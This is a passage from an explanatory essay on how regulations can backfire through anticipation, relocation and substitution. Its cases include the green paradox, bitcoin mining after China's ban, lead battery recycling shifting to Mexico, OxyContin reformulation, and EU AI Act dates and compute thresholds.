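Now suppose the government announces limits on coal that will start next year. The owner expects demand to fall and next year's profit to be only $45, which is worth about $42.90 today, so it makes sense to sell the ton now. Other owners do the same, and the extra supply lowers the price. Power plants and factories respond by burning more coal, so emissions rise before the limits begin.

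The argument fails if mines can't produce more at short notice, or if their customers can't burn more. Even if emissions rise at first, the limits may keep enough coal permanently in the ground to reduce total emissions. Sinn claimed that most existing climate policies make the problem worse, which is true only if every step of the argument holds and the early increase outweighs any later saving.

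Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, described their study as the first empirical test of the theory. They used the US Acid Rain Program, which became law in November 1990 and, from January 1995, limited sulfur dioxide from 263 of the country's dirtiest generating units. Coal companies therefore had four years' notice that their product, particularly high-sulfur coal, would be harder to sell. If Sinn was right, coal prices should have fallen during those four years, and power plants should have burned more coal and switched to dirtier grades.

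Spot prices for coal (prices for immediate delivery) were 9 percent lower in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, after allowing for transport costs, the price of natural gas and other influences. The discount for high-sulfur coal also grew by about 40 percent. This part of the study compares the whole market across the two periods, so some other nationwide change could have caused part of the fall in prices.

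Di Maria and colleagues compared coal use at plants facing the 1995 deadline with coal use at other plants in the same states and found no overall difference. Among the plants facing the deadline, only those that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market burned more, by roughly 14 to 17 percent relative to the others. From 1991 the plants facing the deadline bought cleaner coal on the spot market rather than switching to dirtier coal, apparently to prepare for the new limits.

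So coal companies may have reacted as Sinn predicted, but most of their customers couldn't or didn't want to take advantage of the cheap fuel. Utilities bought most of their coal under long contracts, and many of their plants already ran close to full capacity. It made little sense to expand an old plant for four years of lower prices, and regulators in some states wanted to approve compliance plans in advance. Di Maria and colleagues warn that the same may not hold for climate policy, because countries without strict limits could burn the fuel that others give up. But they also write in *Going Full Circle* that research on the green paradox is mostly stylized theory. The evidence that sellers might want to rush is much stronger than the evidence that rushing has raised emissions.

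### Old power plants and the value of an exemption

The plants in the Acid Rain study were so dirty partly because earlier rules had exempted them. In 1970 Congress limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu of heat, and in 1977 it also required them to remove 70 to 90 percent of the gas after burning the coal. Existing plants faced only state limits, which were usually too loose to matter. Exempting what existed before a set date is called grandfathering.

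New plants now needed costly equipment, which made old plants more valuable, so owners kept their old boilers running longer. As a result, sulfur dioxide emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. The first phase of the Acid Rain Program covered only units that had emitted at least 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu in 1985, more than twice the 1970 limit for new plants.

A rush to buy or build ends when the rule begins, but grandfathering keeps the incentive alive for as long as the old equipment lasts. It also gives owners a reason to make the equipment last longer, which can leave emissions higher than if there had been no rule. Take an old plant that emits 2.5 units a year. Without a rule, its owner would replace it today with one that emits 2.0, for a total of 60 units over 30 years. With a strict rule for new plants, the replacement emits only 1.2, but the owner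 puts it off for *d* years. The rule has no net effect when:

2.5*d* + 1.2 × (30 − *d*) = 60, so *d* ≈ 18.5 years

The total is 49 units if the owner waits 10 years, so the rule still helps, but it rises to 68.5 if the owner waits 25, which means the rule has backfired over this period. Whether the rule helps depends on how long the exemption keeps old equipment in use, which is hard to forecast. According to the 2025 retrospective, the EPA's biggest error on the 2007 truck standard was overestimating how quickly owners would scrap older trucks. However, some of those trucks would have stayed on the road without any standard.

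Governments can create a worse incentive by basing future rights on past behavior. If companies expect free pollution permits in proportion to this year's emissions, every extra ton they emit now earns them permits to use or sell later. In the economic model in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, companies race to emit more, which pushes emissions above the level they would have reached without regulation. These emissions are additional, so the rule backfires while the race lasts, although this result comes from a model and not from an observed race.

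### The EU AI Act's cut-off dates

The EU's AI Act combines long notice with grandfathering. Its strictest requirements for products cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometric identification, and were due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 24, the EU published a law postponing them. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards and other support are ready in time.

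The rules for systems already on the market depend on the type of system. The dates below for high-risk and generative systems come from the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and those for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, come from a compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions.

| On the market before | Type of AI | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
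| August 2025 | General-purpose models | Must comply by August 2027 |
| August 2, 2026 | Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Had until December 2, 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated |
| December 2, 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk systems built into products such as those under EU safety law | Exempt until the design changes significantly |

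A company that has lawfully sold or supplied just one unit of a high-risk system before the date can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Agent Liability EU (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole."

The exemption rewards companies for releasing a system early and leaving its design alone. It is worth more to the maker of a stable hiring tool, who could keep it for years, than to a company that redesigns its software every few months and would soon lose it. Companies might also put off improvements, including some that would make the system safer, to avoid triggering the full requirements. The advantage is smaller for general-purpose models, because the extra time runs out in August 2027 and developers often replace their leading models in well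 under two years.

These dates give companies a reason to rush, but they don't show that any company has. AI developers release new models so often that a launch in July 2025, just before the cut-off for general-purpose models, is weak evidence of a rush. Stronger evidence would be a cluster of launches before the cut-off in Europe but not elsewhere, with companies then avoiding changes to those products. The cut-offs for high-risk systems are still one to two years away, so most of any rush would be yet to come. Some companies may have hurried to beat the original date of August 2026, but they had less reason to after the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

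### Data centers and local moratoria

AI chips are easy to store, so Chinese companies could stockpile them ahead of American export controls. Building a data center takes much longer, so a developer who expects a local ban may have time to rush only the paperwork before it takes effect.

Some American localities adopted moratoria, or temporary bans, on new data centers in 2025 and 2026. If a moratorium exempts projects with an application already on file, developers have good reason to apply before officials vote, even for sites they may never use. Applying costs little compared with building, and it lets them decide later whether to build. Officials can remove most of this incentive by exempting only applications filed before they announce the plan.

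A surge of data center applications before a vote on a moratorium would not necessarily mean extra construction. Developers may abandon many of the projects, and some of the rest would have gone ahead anyway. The surge could also be the reason officials proposed the moratorium, rather than a result of it. Counts of data centers built in the locality and its neighbors would be better evidence of a backfire than counts of applications.

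## Does a rule move the technology to places where it does more harm?

Some businesses respond to a restriction by moving the work to a place where the rule does not apply. If a share *m* of the displaced activity reappears elsewhere, and each unit does *k* times as much harm there, the offset ratio is *m* × *k*. Relocation therefore raises total harm only if:

*m* × *k* > 1

This condition assumes that the activity that doesn't move is as harmful as before. If the rule also makes that activity cleaner, relocation has to do more harm to cancel the benefit.

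How much of an industry moves depends on what moving costs. Suppose a factory could avoid $2 million a year in compliance costs by going abroad, but would pay $500,000 a year more for freight. It would save $1.5 million a year, so a $6 million move would take four years to pay for itself. Moving isn't worthwhile if the other country is likely to adopt the same rule within that time. Moving is cheapest when equipment, inputs and products are easy to ship and customers don't care where the work happens.

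### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Few industries are as easy to move as bitcoin mining. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners use specialized computers to compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the public record and receives new bitcoins. They need only the computers, cheap electricity and an internet connection, and some keep their computers in shipping containers.

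In early 2021 China hosted about 44 percent of the world's bitcoin mining. On May 21 a committee of its State Council promised a crackdown, partly to reduce carbon emissions. Within a month the four provinces with about 90 percent of Chinese mining had ordered miners to shut down. By early July the bitcoin network's total computing power had fallen by 45 percent.

Bitcoin's design then encouraged mining elsewhere. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing game so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines compete. With 45 percent of the computing power gone, each remaining machine would win about 80 percent more bitcoins on average (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8), so the ban made mining more attractive even to people who had never owned a machine in China. By December the network had almost recovered, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining*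 (2022).

George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, used customs records to find that China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30 percent relative to exports of similar electronics, mainly because of sales to the United States. Within the United States, the machines went mostly to states that already had large mining operations, such as Texas and Georgia. Many machines also went to Kazakhstan, whose share of world mining reached 18 percent in August 2021.

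### Did bitcoin mining become dirtier?

De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) gave the first widely cited answer in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*. They used internet addresses to estimate how much mining took place in each country, then assumed that miners used each country's average mix of electricity. Renewable sources supplied an estimated 41.6 percent of the network's power in 2020 but only 25.1 percent in August 2021, while the share of natural gas doubled to about 31 percent. Chinese miners used to move to Sichuan and Yunnan in the rainy season for cheap hydropower, and China's ban cut them off from it. Some went to Kazakhstan, where the grid relied on old, inefficient coal plants.

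*A deep dive into Bitcoin’s environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022), a later Cambridge estimate, also showed an increase, but a smaller one. The table gives both estimates in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, though Neumueller also counts other greenhouse gases.

| Estimate | 2020 average | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues | 478 | 558 (August 2021) | +17% |
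| Neumueller | 491 | 532 (2021 average) | +8% |
| Neumueller | 491 | 507 (January 2022) | +3% |

The 17 percent figure is unreliable because it was measured in August 2021, when some of the mining that seemed to be abroad was probably still in China. China's recorded share of mining was zero in July and August, then 22 percent in September. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, and at first hid by routing their connections through other countries.

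Total emissions depend on how much electricity miners use as well as on carbon per kilowatt-hour, so even a correct figure for carbon per kilowatt-hour is not enough to determine whether the ban backfired. A 17 percent rise in carbon per kilowatt-hour would still mean lower emissions if the ban reduced electricity use by more than about 14 percent.

A country's average electricity mix can also be misleading, because the harm depends on which power plants produce less when miners leave and more when they arrive. When a miner in Yunnan switches off, the dam keeps running, and its power can replace coal power somewhere else. To measure this, George and colleagues compared electricity records from mining and non-mining provinces before and after the ban. Fossil-fuel generation fell in the mining provinces, even in Yunnan, where more than 80 percent of electricity is renewable. In American mining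 states, the extra power also came mainly from fossil fuels. Old coal plants there ran 1.8 more hours a day, while similar plants in other states were winding down.

### Did the mining ban backfire?

In the two years after the ban, fossil-fuel generation fell by an estimated 1,421 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each of the four Chinese provinces and rose by 426 in each of five American states. Dividing the harm added by the harm removed gives:

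offset ratio = (5 × 426) ÷ (4 × 1,421) ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for electricity use gives 0.31. On these figures, relocation cancelled about a third of the ban's benefit.

The true ratio could be higher. The estimates above come from a single model of both countries. When George and colleagues analyzed each country separately, they found a smaller fall in China, of 953 GWh per province, and a similar rise in the United States, of 411 GWh per state, which gives a ratio of 0.54. Neither ratio includes Kazakhstan. If its 18 percent share of mining in August 2021 ran entirely on fossil fuels, it would have used roughly 1,800 GWh a month, based on de Vries and colleagues' estimate of the network's total power use. Adding all of that electricity raises the two ratios to about 0.7 and 1.0.

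Adding all of it is too pessimistic, since Kazakhstan had miners before the ban, and George and colleagues found no significant rise in electricity use in mining countries other than the United States. American mining was also growing quickly before the ban, so some of the increase there might have happened anyway. But Kazakhstan's coal plants emit more carbon per unit of electricity than China's. The ban probably reduced emissions overall, though the ratio of 0.37 makes that look more certain than it is.

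Some of the mining has since returned to China, or is no longer hidden. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), citing Reuters, put China third in the world, with 14 percent of mining, much of it in provinces with cheap electricity such as Xinjiang.

The industry also seems to have become cleaner. In a survey for the Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, miners got 8.9 percent of their electricity from coal in 2024, compared with an estimated 36.6 percent in 2022. The survey figures reported by the University of Cambridge imply about 290 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, far below every estimate in the table. But the survey covered only 48 percent of world mining and relied heavily on American companies, and miners hiding from the Chinese authorities had little reason to answer it. The survey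 also can't show how clean mining would be today if China had never banned it.

### Battery recycling moves to Mexico

Unlike carbon dioxide, lead mostly harms the people who live near its source, so moving a lead plant also changes who gets hurt.

In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on airborne lead from 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter to 0.15. Most of the plants that exceeded the new limit recycled lead from used car batteries. Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen studied the effects in both countries in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*.

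Lead levels at monitors within two miles of the affected American plants fell by 0.242 micrograms from an average of 0.549, or 44 percent, compared with monitors near plants that already met the limit. Part of the improvement came about because the United States recycled less lead. Its output of recycled lead fell by 13 percent between 2007 and 2014, and five of the 15 plants operating in 2007 closed.

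Exports of used batteries to Mexico were steady from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. At Mexican recycling plants, value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs) grew by 243 percent from 2008 to 2013, after growing by 62 percent in the previous five years. In similar Mexican industries, value added fell slightly.

Nobody regularly measured lead in the air outside Mexico City, so Tanaka and colleagues looked for effects on newborns. They compared mothers living within two miles of a recycling plant with mothers living two to four miles away who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. Both groups faced the same changes in the local economy and hospital care, but the mothers living closer would have breathed more lead.

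In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 4.8 percentage points among mothers living near a plant, from 12.8 percent before 2009. The increase began that year, with no sign of an earlier upward trend. Across all types of hospital, the share rose by 2.0 points, from 9.5 percent. That rise came entirely from the Ministry of Health hospitals, as private and other public hospitals showed no significant change.

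These effects are large compared with those in most studies of pollution and birth weight. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that this is because recycling plants emit unusually large amounts of a very toxic metal and because the mothers had limited access to good health care. The researchers found no consistent effect on premature births or on the chance of a live birth.

The American rule harmed people in Mexico, but we don't know whether it did more harm than good. Tanaka and colleagues did not measure how much health improved near the American plants. Earlier research suggests that the gains for newborns there were small, but it did not look specifically at lead in the air. People near the affected plants may also have benefited more than average, because they were poorer than people near other plants that emit lead.

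The legal limits also don't show whether the work became more harmful when it moved. Mexico's limit was ten times higher than the new American limit but the same as the old one. The relocated work would be more harmful than it had been in the United States only if the Mexican plants had worse equipment, weaker enforcement, or more people or more vulnerable people living nearby. For the rule to increase harm overall, that added harm would also have to outweigh the benefit from the American plants that stayed open and reduced their emissions.

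Battery recycling was unusually likely to move because cleaner equipment is expensive and both used batteries and recycled lead are easy to transport. In many other industries, the plants that would pay most to cut pollution are also the hardest to move.

### Why European factories mostly stayed

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and has let companies trade the permits. Critics warned that industry would leave. Multinationals could move most easily because they already owned plants in other countries.

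Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, examined 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 that the permit system covered. Europe's share of total emissions did not fall faster at the covered companies than at the others, as would be expected if they had moved emissions abroad. This was true even of the energy-intensive companies that the European Commission considered most likely to leave. The results rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent, meaning that for every 100 tons the companies cut in Europe, they added at most 14 elsewhere.

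Permits were cheap for much of this period, and the EU gave many of them free to the industries it thought most at risk, so a higher carbon price might have had a larger effect. The study also would not detect a European company losing customers to a foreign rival. Such losses would increase Europe's net imports, but Naegele and Zaklan (2019), whose work Dechezleprêtre and colleagues review, found no sign that the system had increased them.

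Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, found that some emissions moved from Europe to Africa. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, emissions around the African subsidiaries of French companies rose by about 2.4 percent more than emissions around those of German companies, which faced no such tax. Across more than 1,500 multinationals, emissions also rose more at the African subsidiaries of companies that faced higher carbon prices in Europe.

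The two studies can both be right, because a small percentage rise in a company's African emissions may be tiny compared with its European emissions. If a company emits 100 tons in Europe and 5 in Africa, a 2 percent rise in Africa adds 0.1 tons. If the company cut 10 tons in Europe, that rise would offset 1 percent of the cut, a leakage rate to Africa of 1 percent.

Känzig and colleagues also found that higher European carbon prices had no significant effect on total worldwide emissions among companies that reported them. This result is harder to reconcile with low leakage. The companies may have moved their emissions instead of cutting them, or the sample may have been too small to detect a modest cut.

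### When a rule spreads abroad

A company can avoid a rule by moving its factory only if the rule applies to the factory. If the rule applies to the product, the company must comply wherever the factory is or lose its customers in the market the rule covers. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries through companies that want to sell in Europe. If making two versions of a product costs more than meeting the stricter EU rule everywhere, a company will sell the European version worldwide. The rule then reduces harm abroad as well, and the offset ratio becomes negative.

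After the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple put that port on new iPhones worldwide in 2023. When another EU law forced it to allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple changed the software for European users but not for most of the world. Making separate regional versions costs more for hardware than for software, so AI rules will often spread less easily than rules about physical products.

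Something similar may have happened with carbon. The companies that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied also reduced their emissions outside Europe. One possible reason is that a company that develops cleaner technology for its European plants can use it in its other plants too.

### Have AI rules moved AI?

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell or supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer can't avoid the Act by moving from Paris to Texas, but it can by keeping its product out of Europe.

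Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe several times because of laws other than the AI Act. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but did not open it in the EU until two months later. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring after the country's privacy regulator objected to how it used personal data. In 2024 Apple held back some AI features from iPhones in the EU, citing competition law, and released them there the following spring. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold from the EU AI models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. These cases all came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the effects of those duties.

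These decisions didn't move harm abroad either. Americans would have received the same products anyway, so keeping the products out of Europe reduced use there without adding much elsewhere. Europeans lost whatever benefits the products offered, at least for a time.

There is much less evidence that AI rules have caused developers to move their offices or training runs, although companies have threatened to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Opponents of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, warned in 2024 that it would drive developers out of the state, but the governor vetoed it, so their prediction was never tested.

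A company has good reason to exaggerate a threat to relocate while lawmakers are still deciding. Carbon pricing is a useful comparison. In a survey of about 800 European manufacturers, companies in the carbon permit system were more likely than others to say that future carbon prices could make them shrink their European operations. Those answers were a poor guide to what happened, since studies of what companies did have found little relocation. The answers weren't necessarily dishonest, because the companies may have been imagining much higher prices than they ended up paying.

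Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is harder to move than bitcoin mining. Developers need large numbers of scarce chips, researchers willing to live nearby, and enough electricity for enormous data centers. George and colleagues point out that AI data centers also have advanced cooling systems and fiber-optic connections that nobody can pack into a container. Even bitcoin miners who already have land and power can't easily switch to AI. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports preliminary survey results in which only about 10 percent of miners had used any of their power for AI or similar computing, and the cost of conversion was the main obstacle.

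Computing work is easier to move abroad than a data center, because a developer can rent a data center in another country and run it remotely. Some Chinese companies do this to get around American limits on chip exports. A rule that covers only training within a country's borders is therefore easier to avoid than one that covers every model sold there. Serving customers from far away can cause delays, but distance matters little for training as long as the developer can move the data and protect the finished model.

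Suppose a safety rule leads a developer to train its model abroad and then release it worldwide. The model is about as dangerous wherever it is trained, so *k* is close to 1 and the rule makes the model neither safer nor more dangerous. Harm would increase if the new location had weaker security against theft. It would also increase if the work passed to less careful developers, which is a common objection to pausing AI development.

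## Do limits on one version of a technology bring in a worse one?

People can switch to a substitute because every rule covers some products and not others. Officials have to check whether a product is covered, so they tend to use something easy to measure, such as a car's weight or a ship's tonnage, even if it isn't what causes the harm. Companies can then redesign the product to change the measurement without making the product less harmful.

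As with relocation, total harm rises only if *m* × *k* is above 1, where *m* is now the share of users who switch and *k* is how harmful the substitute is compared with the original. People usually preferred the restricted version, so some will quit instead of switching, which keeps *m* below 1.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy standards set easier targets for heavier cars, in steps. Under the standard that applied until 2010, the target was 13 kilometers per liter for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kilograms. A company could therefore lower a 1,500-kilogram car's target by 19 percent if it added 20 kilograms.

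In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) looked for signs of this in the weights of all new models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. If companies had ignored the steps, the number of models should have changed smoothly with weight. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts between the steps and compared it with the number of models at each step. From 2001 to 2008, there were almost four times as many models at 1,520 kilograms as the curve predicted, and more than eight times as many at 2,020. When the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, the clusters moved to the new steps, which is hard to explain by anything other than the rule.

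Ito and Sallee estimate that about 10 percent of models gained weight because of the steps, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the standard. They also protect their own occupants but are more dangerous to everyone else on the road. An extra 110 kilograms makes a car about 0.02 percentage points more likely to be involved in a death over its lifetime. Japan buys about 5 million new cars a year, so if 10 percent of them are heavier, each year's cars will cause roughly 100 extra deaths over their lifetimes. Ito and Sallee's figure is 103, compared with about 6,000 road deaths a year. The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that the altered models sold as well as the others.

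These results don't show that the standards backfired, because they don't compare the standards with having none. The smooth curve represents what cars would have weighed under an equally strict standard that ignored weight. Without any standard, companies would have had less reason to improve fuel economy, and the extra fuel their cars burned could easily have exceeded the fuel saved by lighter bodies. A University of Chicago commentary on the study similarly argues that an inefficient regulation is sometimes better than none.

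Governments also have a reason to take weight into account, since a single target for all cars would cost the makers of large cars much more than the makers of small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a single target if companies could not trade credits. A single target with trading did better still, because it spread the costs without rewarding companies for adding weight.

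American standards have long been easier for "light trucks," a category that includes most large SUVs, than for cars. Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to more than 60 percent by 2022. The easier standard gave companies a reason to design family vehicles that qualified as trucks, but cheap gasoline, changing tastes and a 25 percent tariff on imported pickups also helped the category grow. Since the early 2010s the targets have also depended on the area between a vehicle's wheels. They follow a smooth curve with no steps for vehicles to cluster at, which makes any effect on size harder to detect.

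### OxyContin and heroin

A substitute did prove much more dangerous in the case of OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Each pill held a large dose meant to be released over 12 hours, but people could crush it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the maker, Purdue Pharma, switched to a pill that was hard to crush or dissolve.

No law required Purdue to change its pill. In *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) found from internal documents that the company first considered an abuse-deterrent pill as a way to protect its patents. It eventually released the pill in consultation with the US Food and Drug Administration, ahead of guidelines it expected. But the change had much the same effect as a rule banning the old pill and allowing the new one, so it is good evidence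 of what such a rule would do.

The new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, which fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014 in a national survey. Over the same years, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people after a decade of little change.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) tested whether the new pill had caused the rise in heroin deaths. Purdue switched pills in every state at once, but OxyContin misuse was more common in some states than others. Before 2010, the share of people misusing it ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the highest misuse rates.

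After 2010, heroin deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been high than in states where it had been low. Before then, deaths in the two groups had followed nearly identical paths. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, enough to explain as much as 80 percent of the national increase between 2010 and 2013. High misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a larger rise, so a broader crackdown on opioids is less likely to have been responsible.

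In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used a statistical test to find the month when the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed. The result was September 2010, the month after OxyContin was reformulated. None of the seven other opioids that the government tracks turned downward at that time. Heroin deaths grew fastest in states that had both an established heroin market and heavy use of oxycodone.

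Neither study found that the new pill had reduced overdose deaths overall. Evans and colleagues concluded that about one heroin death had replaced each opioid death prevented. According to the American Economic Association, Alpert cautioned that the new pill might still keep people from starting to misuse opioids in the long run.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and found that the outcome had worsened. People who switched to heroin were buying from illegal suppliers, who later mixed in fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid. From 2013, deaths involving fentanyl rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Cocaine deaths also rose most in those states, but only those in which the victims had also taken synthetic opioids. More people there were entering treatment for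 heroin for the first time, so there was no sign that the new pill was preventing addiction.

Powell and Pacula estimate that by 2017 the new pill had added 11.6 overdose deaths per 100,000 people, more than doubling the rate. If that is right, the pill clearly backfired, but the exact figure is uncertain because it depends on predicting deaths in a country with no OxyContin misuse, and every state had some. Comparisons between actual states are more reliable. A state whose earlier misuse rate was 0.23 points higher, a typical difference, had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 in 2017.

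Other researchers doubt that OxyContin was so important. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) finds that many users moved to generic oxycodone, and that the new pill had no significant effect on deaths from prescription opioids. According to the paper, some users may have switched to heroin, but the new pill alone did not cause the heroin epidemic. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied West Virginia, where most opioid pills were not OxyContin. Total pill shipments there began to fall about a year after the reformulation, and the rise in the share of deaths involving illegal opioids matched that fall better than it matched the reformulation.

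If Lundstrom and colleagues are right, people still turned to illegal drugs when legal ones became scarce, but a different restriction was mainly responsible. Either way, substitution was unusually dangerous with opioids. Dependent users had a strong need for a replacement, so *m* was high, and the illegal drugs varied unpredictably in strength, so *k* was high too.

### Mutation breeding in crops

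A substitute that escapes a rule isn't always more dangerous than what the rule covers. In mutation breeding, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals that alter their DNA at random, then keep the plants with useful traits. Genetic engineers instead insert chosen genes, and gene editing changes the DNA at a chosen place. The EU requires a safety assessment and approval before anyone can sell a genetically engineered crop, but it exempts crops from the older random methods because of their long safety record. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops were subject to the full requirements.

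Companies therefore have a reason to use mutation breeding if it can produce the trait they want. The chemical company BASF, for example, sells Clearfield rice and wheat, which survive a weedkiller because of mutations and contain no inserted genes. It isn't clear how much mutation breeding the rules have caused. Breeders began using the method decades before genetic engineering existed. It has produced more than 3,000 crop varieties, many of which would exist without the rules.

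Mutation breeding is less scrutinized than genetic engineering, but nobody has shown that the crops it produces are more dangerous. Random mutation disturbs more of a plant's DNA than the breeder intends, and in 2004 a committee of the US National Academies judged it more likely than genetic engineering to have unintended effects. Those effects are not necessarily harmful, however. Breeders discard plants with visible defects and cross the rest with ordinary varieties, and people have eaten the results for decades without clear evidence of harm.

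A crop's risks can depend more on its traits than on how breeders produced it. In the southern United States, Clearfield rice, which resists a weedkiller, has passed that resistance on to weedy rice, a relative that invades rice fields. The weedkiller no longer controls some of these weeds. Rice with an engineered resistance gene could cause the same problem. Canada requires safety assessments for plants with new traits, regardless of how breeders produced them. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, which would reduce the regulatory advantage of breeding by random mutation.

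### Battleships and aircraft carriers

Arms-control treaties also depend on what the parties can measure. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build battleships. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and less for France and Italy. It also stopped most construction of these ships for ten years.

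The treaty left the American and Japanese navies with huge unfinished hulls that they could not complete as planned. It allowed each country to turn two of these hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, although the limit for other carriers was 27,000. The United States built the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan built the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

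Aircraft carriers predated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain had one in service by 1918, Japan launched one in 1921, and the United States was already converting a coal ship. Historians disagree about how much the treaty sped up carrier development. John Kuehn argues in *Agents of Innovation* (2008) that its limits pushed American planners toward carriers and other new ideas. Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles, who compared American and British carriers, put more weight on how each navy organized its aviation. The treaty can't be the whole explanation, because American naval aviation pulled ahead of Britain's even though both countries had the same carrier allowance of 135,000 tons.

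Cruisers are a closer parallel to the Japanese cars. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies that could not build battleships began building cruisers up to both limits. The race continued until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the total tonnage of cruisers as well.

The Washington treaty seems unlikely to have made its signatories' fleets more dangerous. Without it, they would probably have finished many of the battleships and built carriers too, although perhaps smaller ones at first.

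### Compute thresholds for AI

Several AI laws apply only to models that took a large amount of computing power, or compute, to train. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, using a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵. Above that threshold, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk," and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

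Compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that compute and model size are often poor proxies for the harm a model could do, which depends on how people use it. They recommend using such proxies sparingly and regulating uses and effects instead.

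Compute is also becoming a worse measure of capability because developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate it halves three times in two years:

10²⁵ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴

A model trained with an eighth of the compute set by the EU threshold would then have a capability that once required a model at the threshold. Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips have also built strong models with relatively little compute.

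Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it generate more reasoning for each problem. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a model that generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 uses 100 times as much compute on the answer. Its training compute doesn't change, so a threshold based on training compute would treat both uses the same way, even if the longer reasoning lets the model solve much harder problems.

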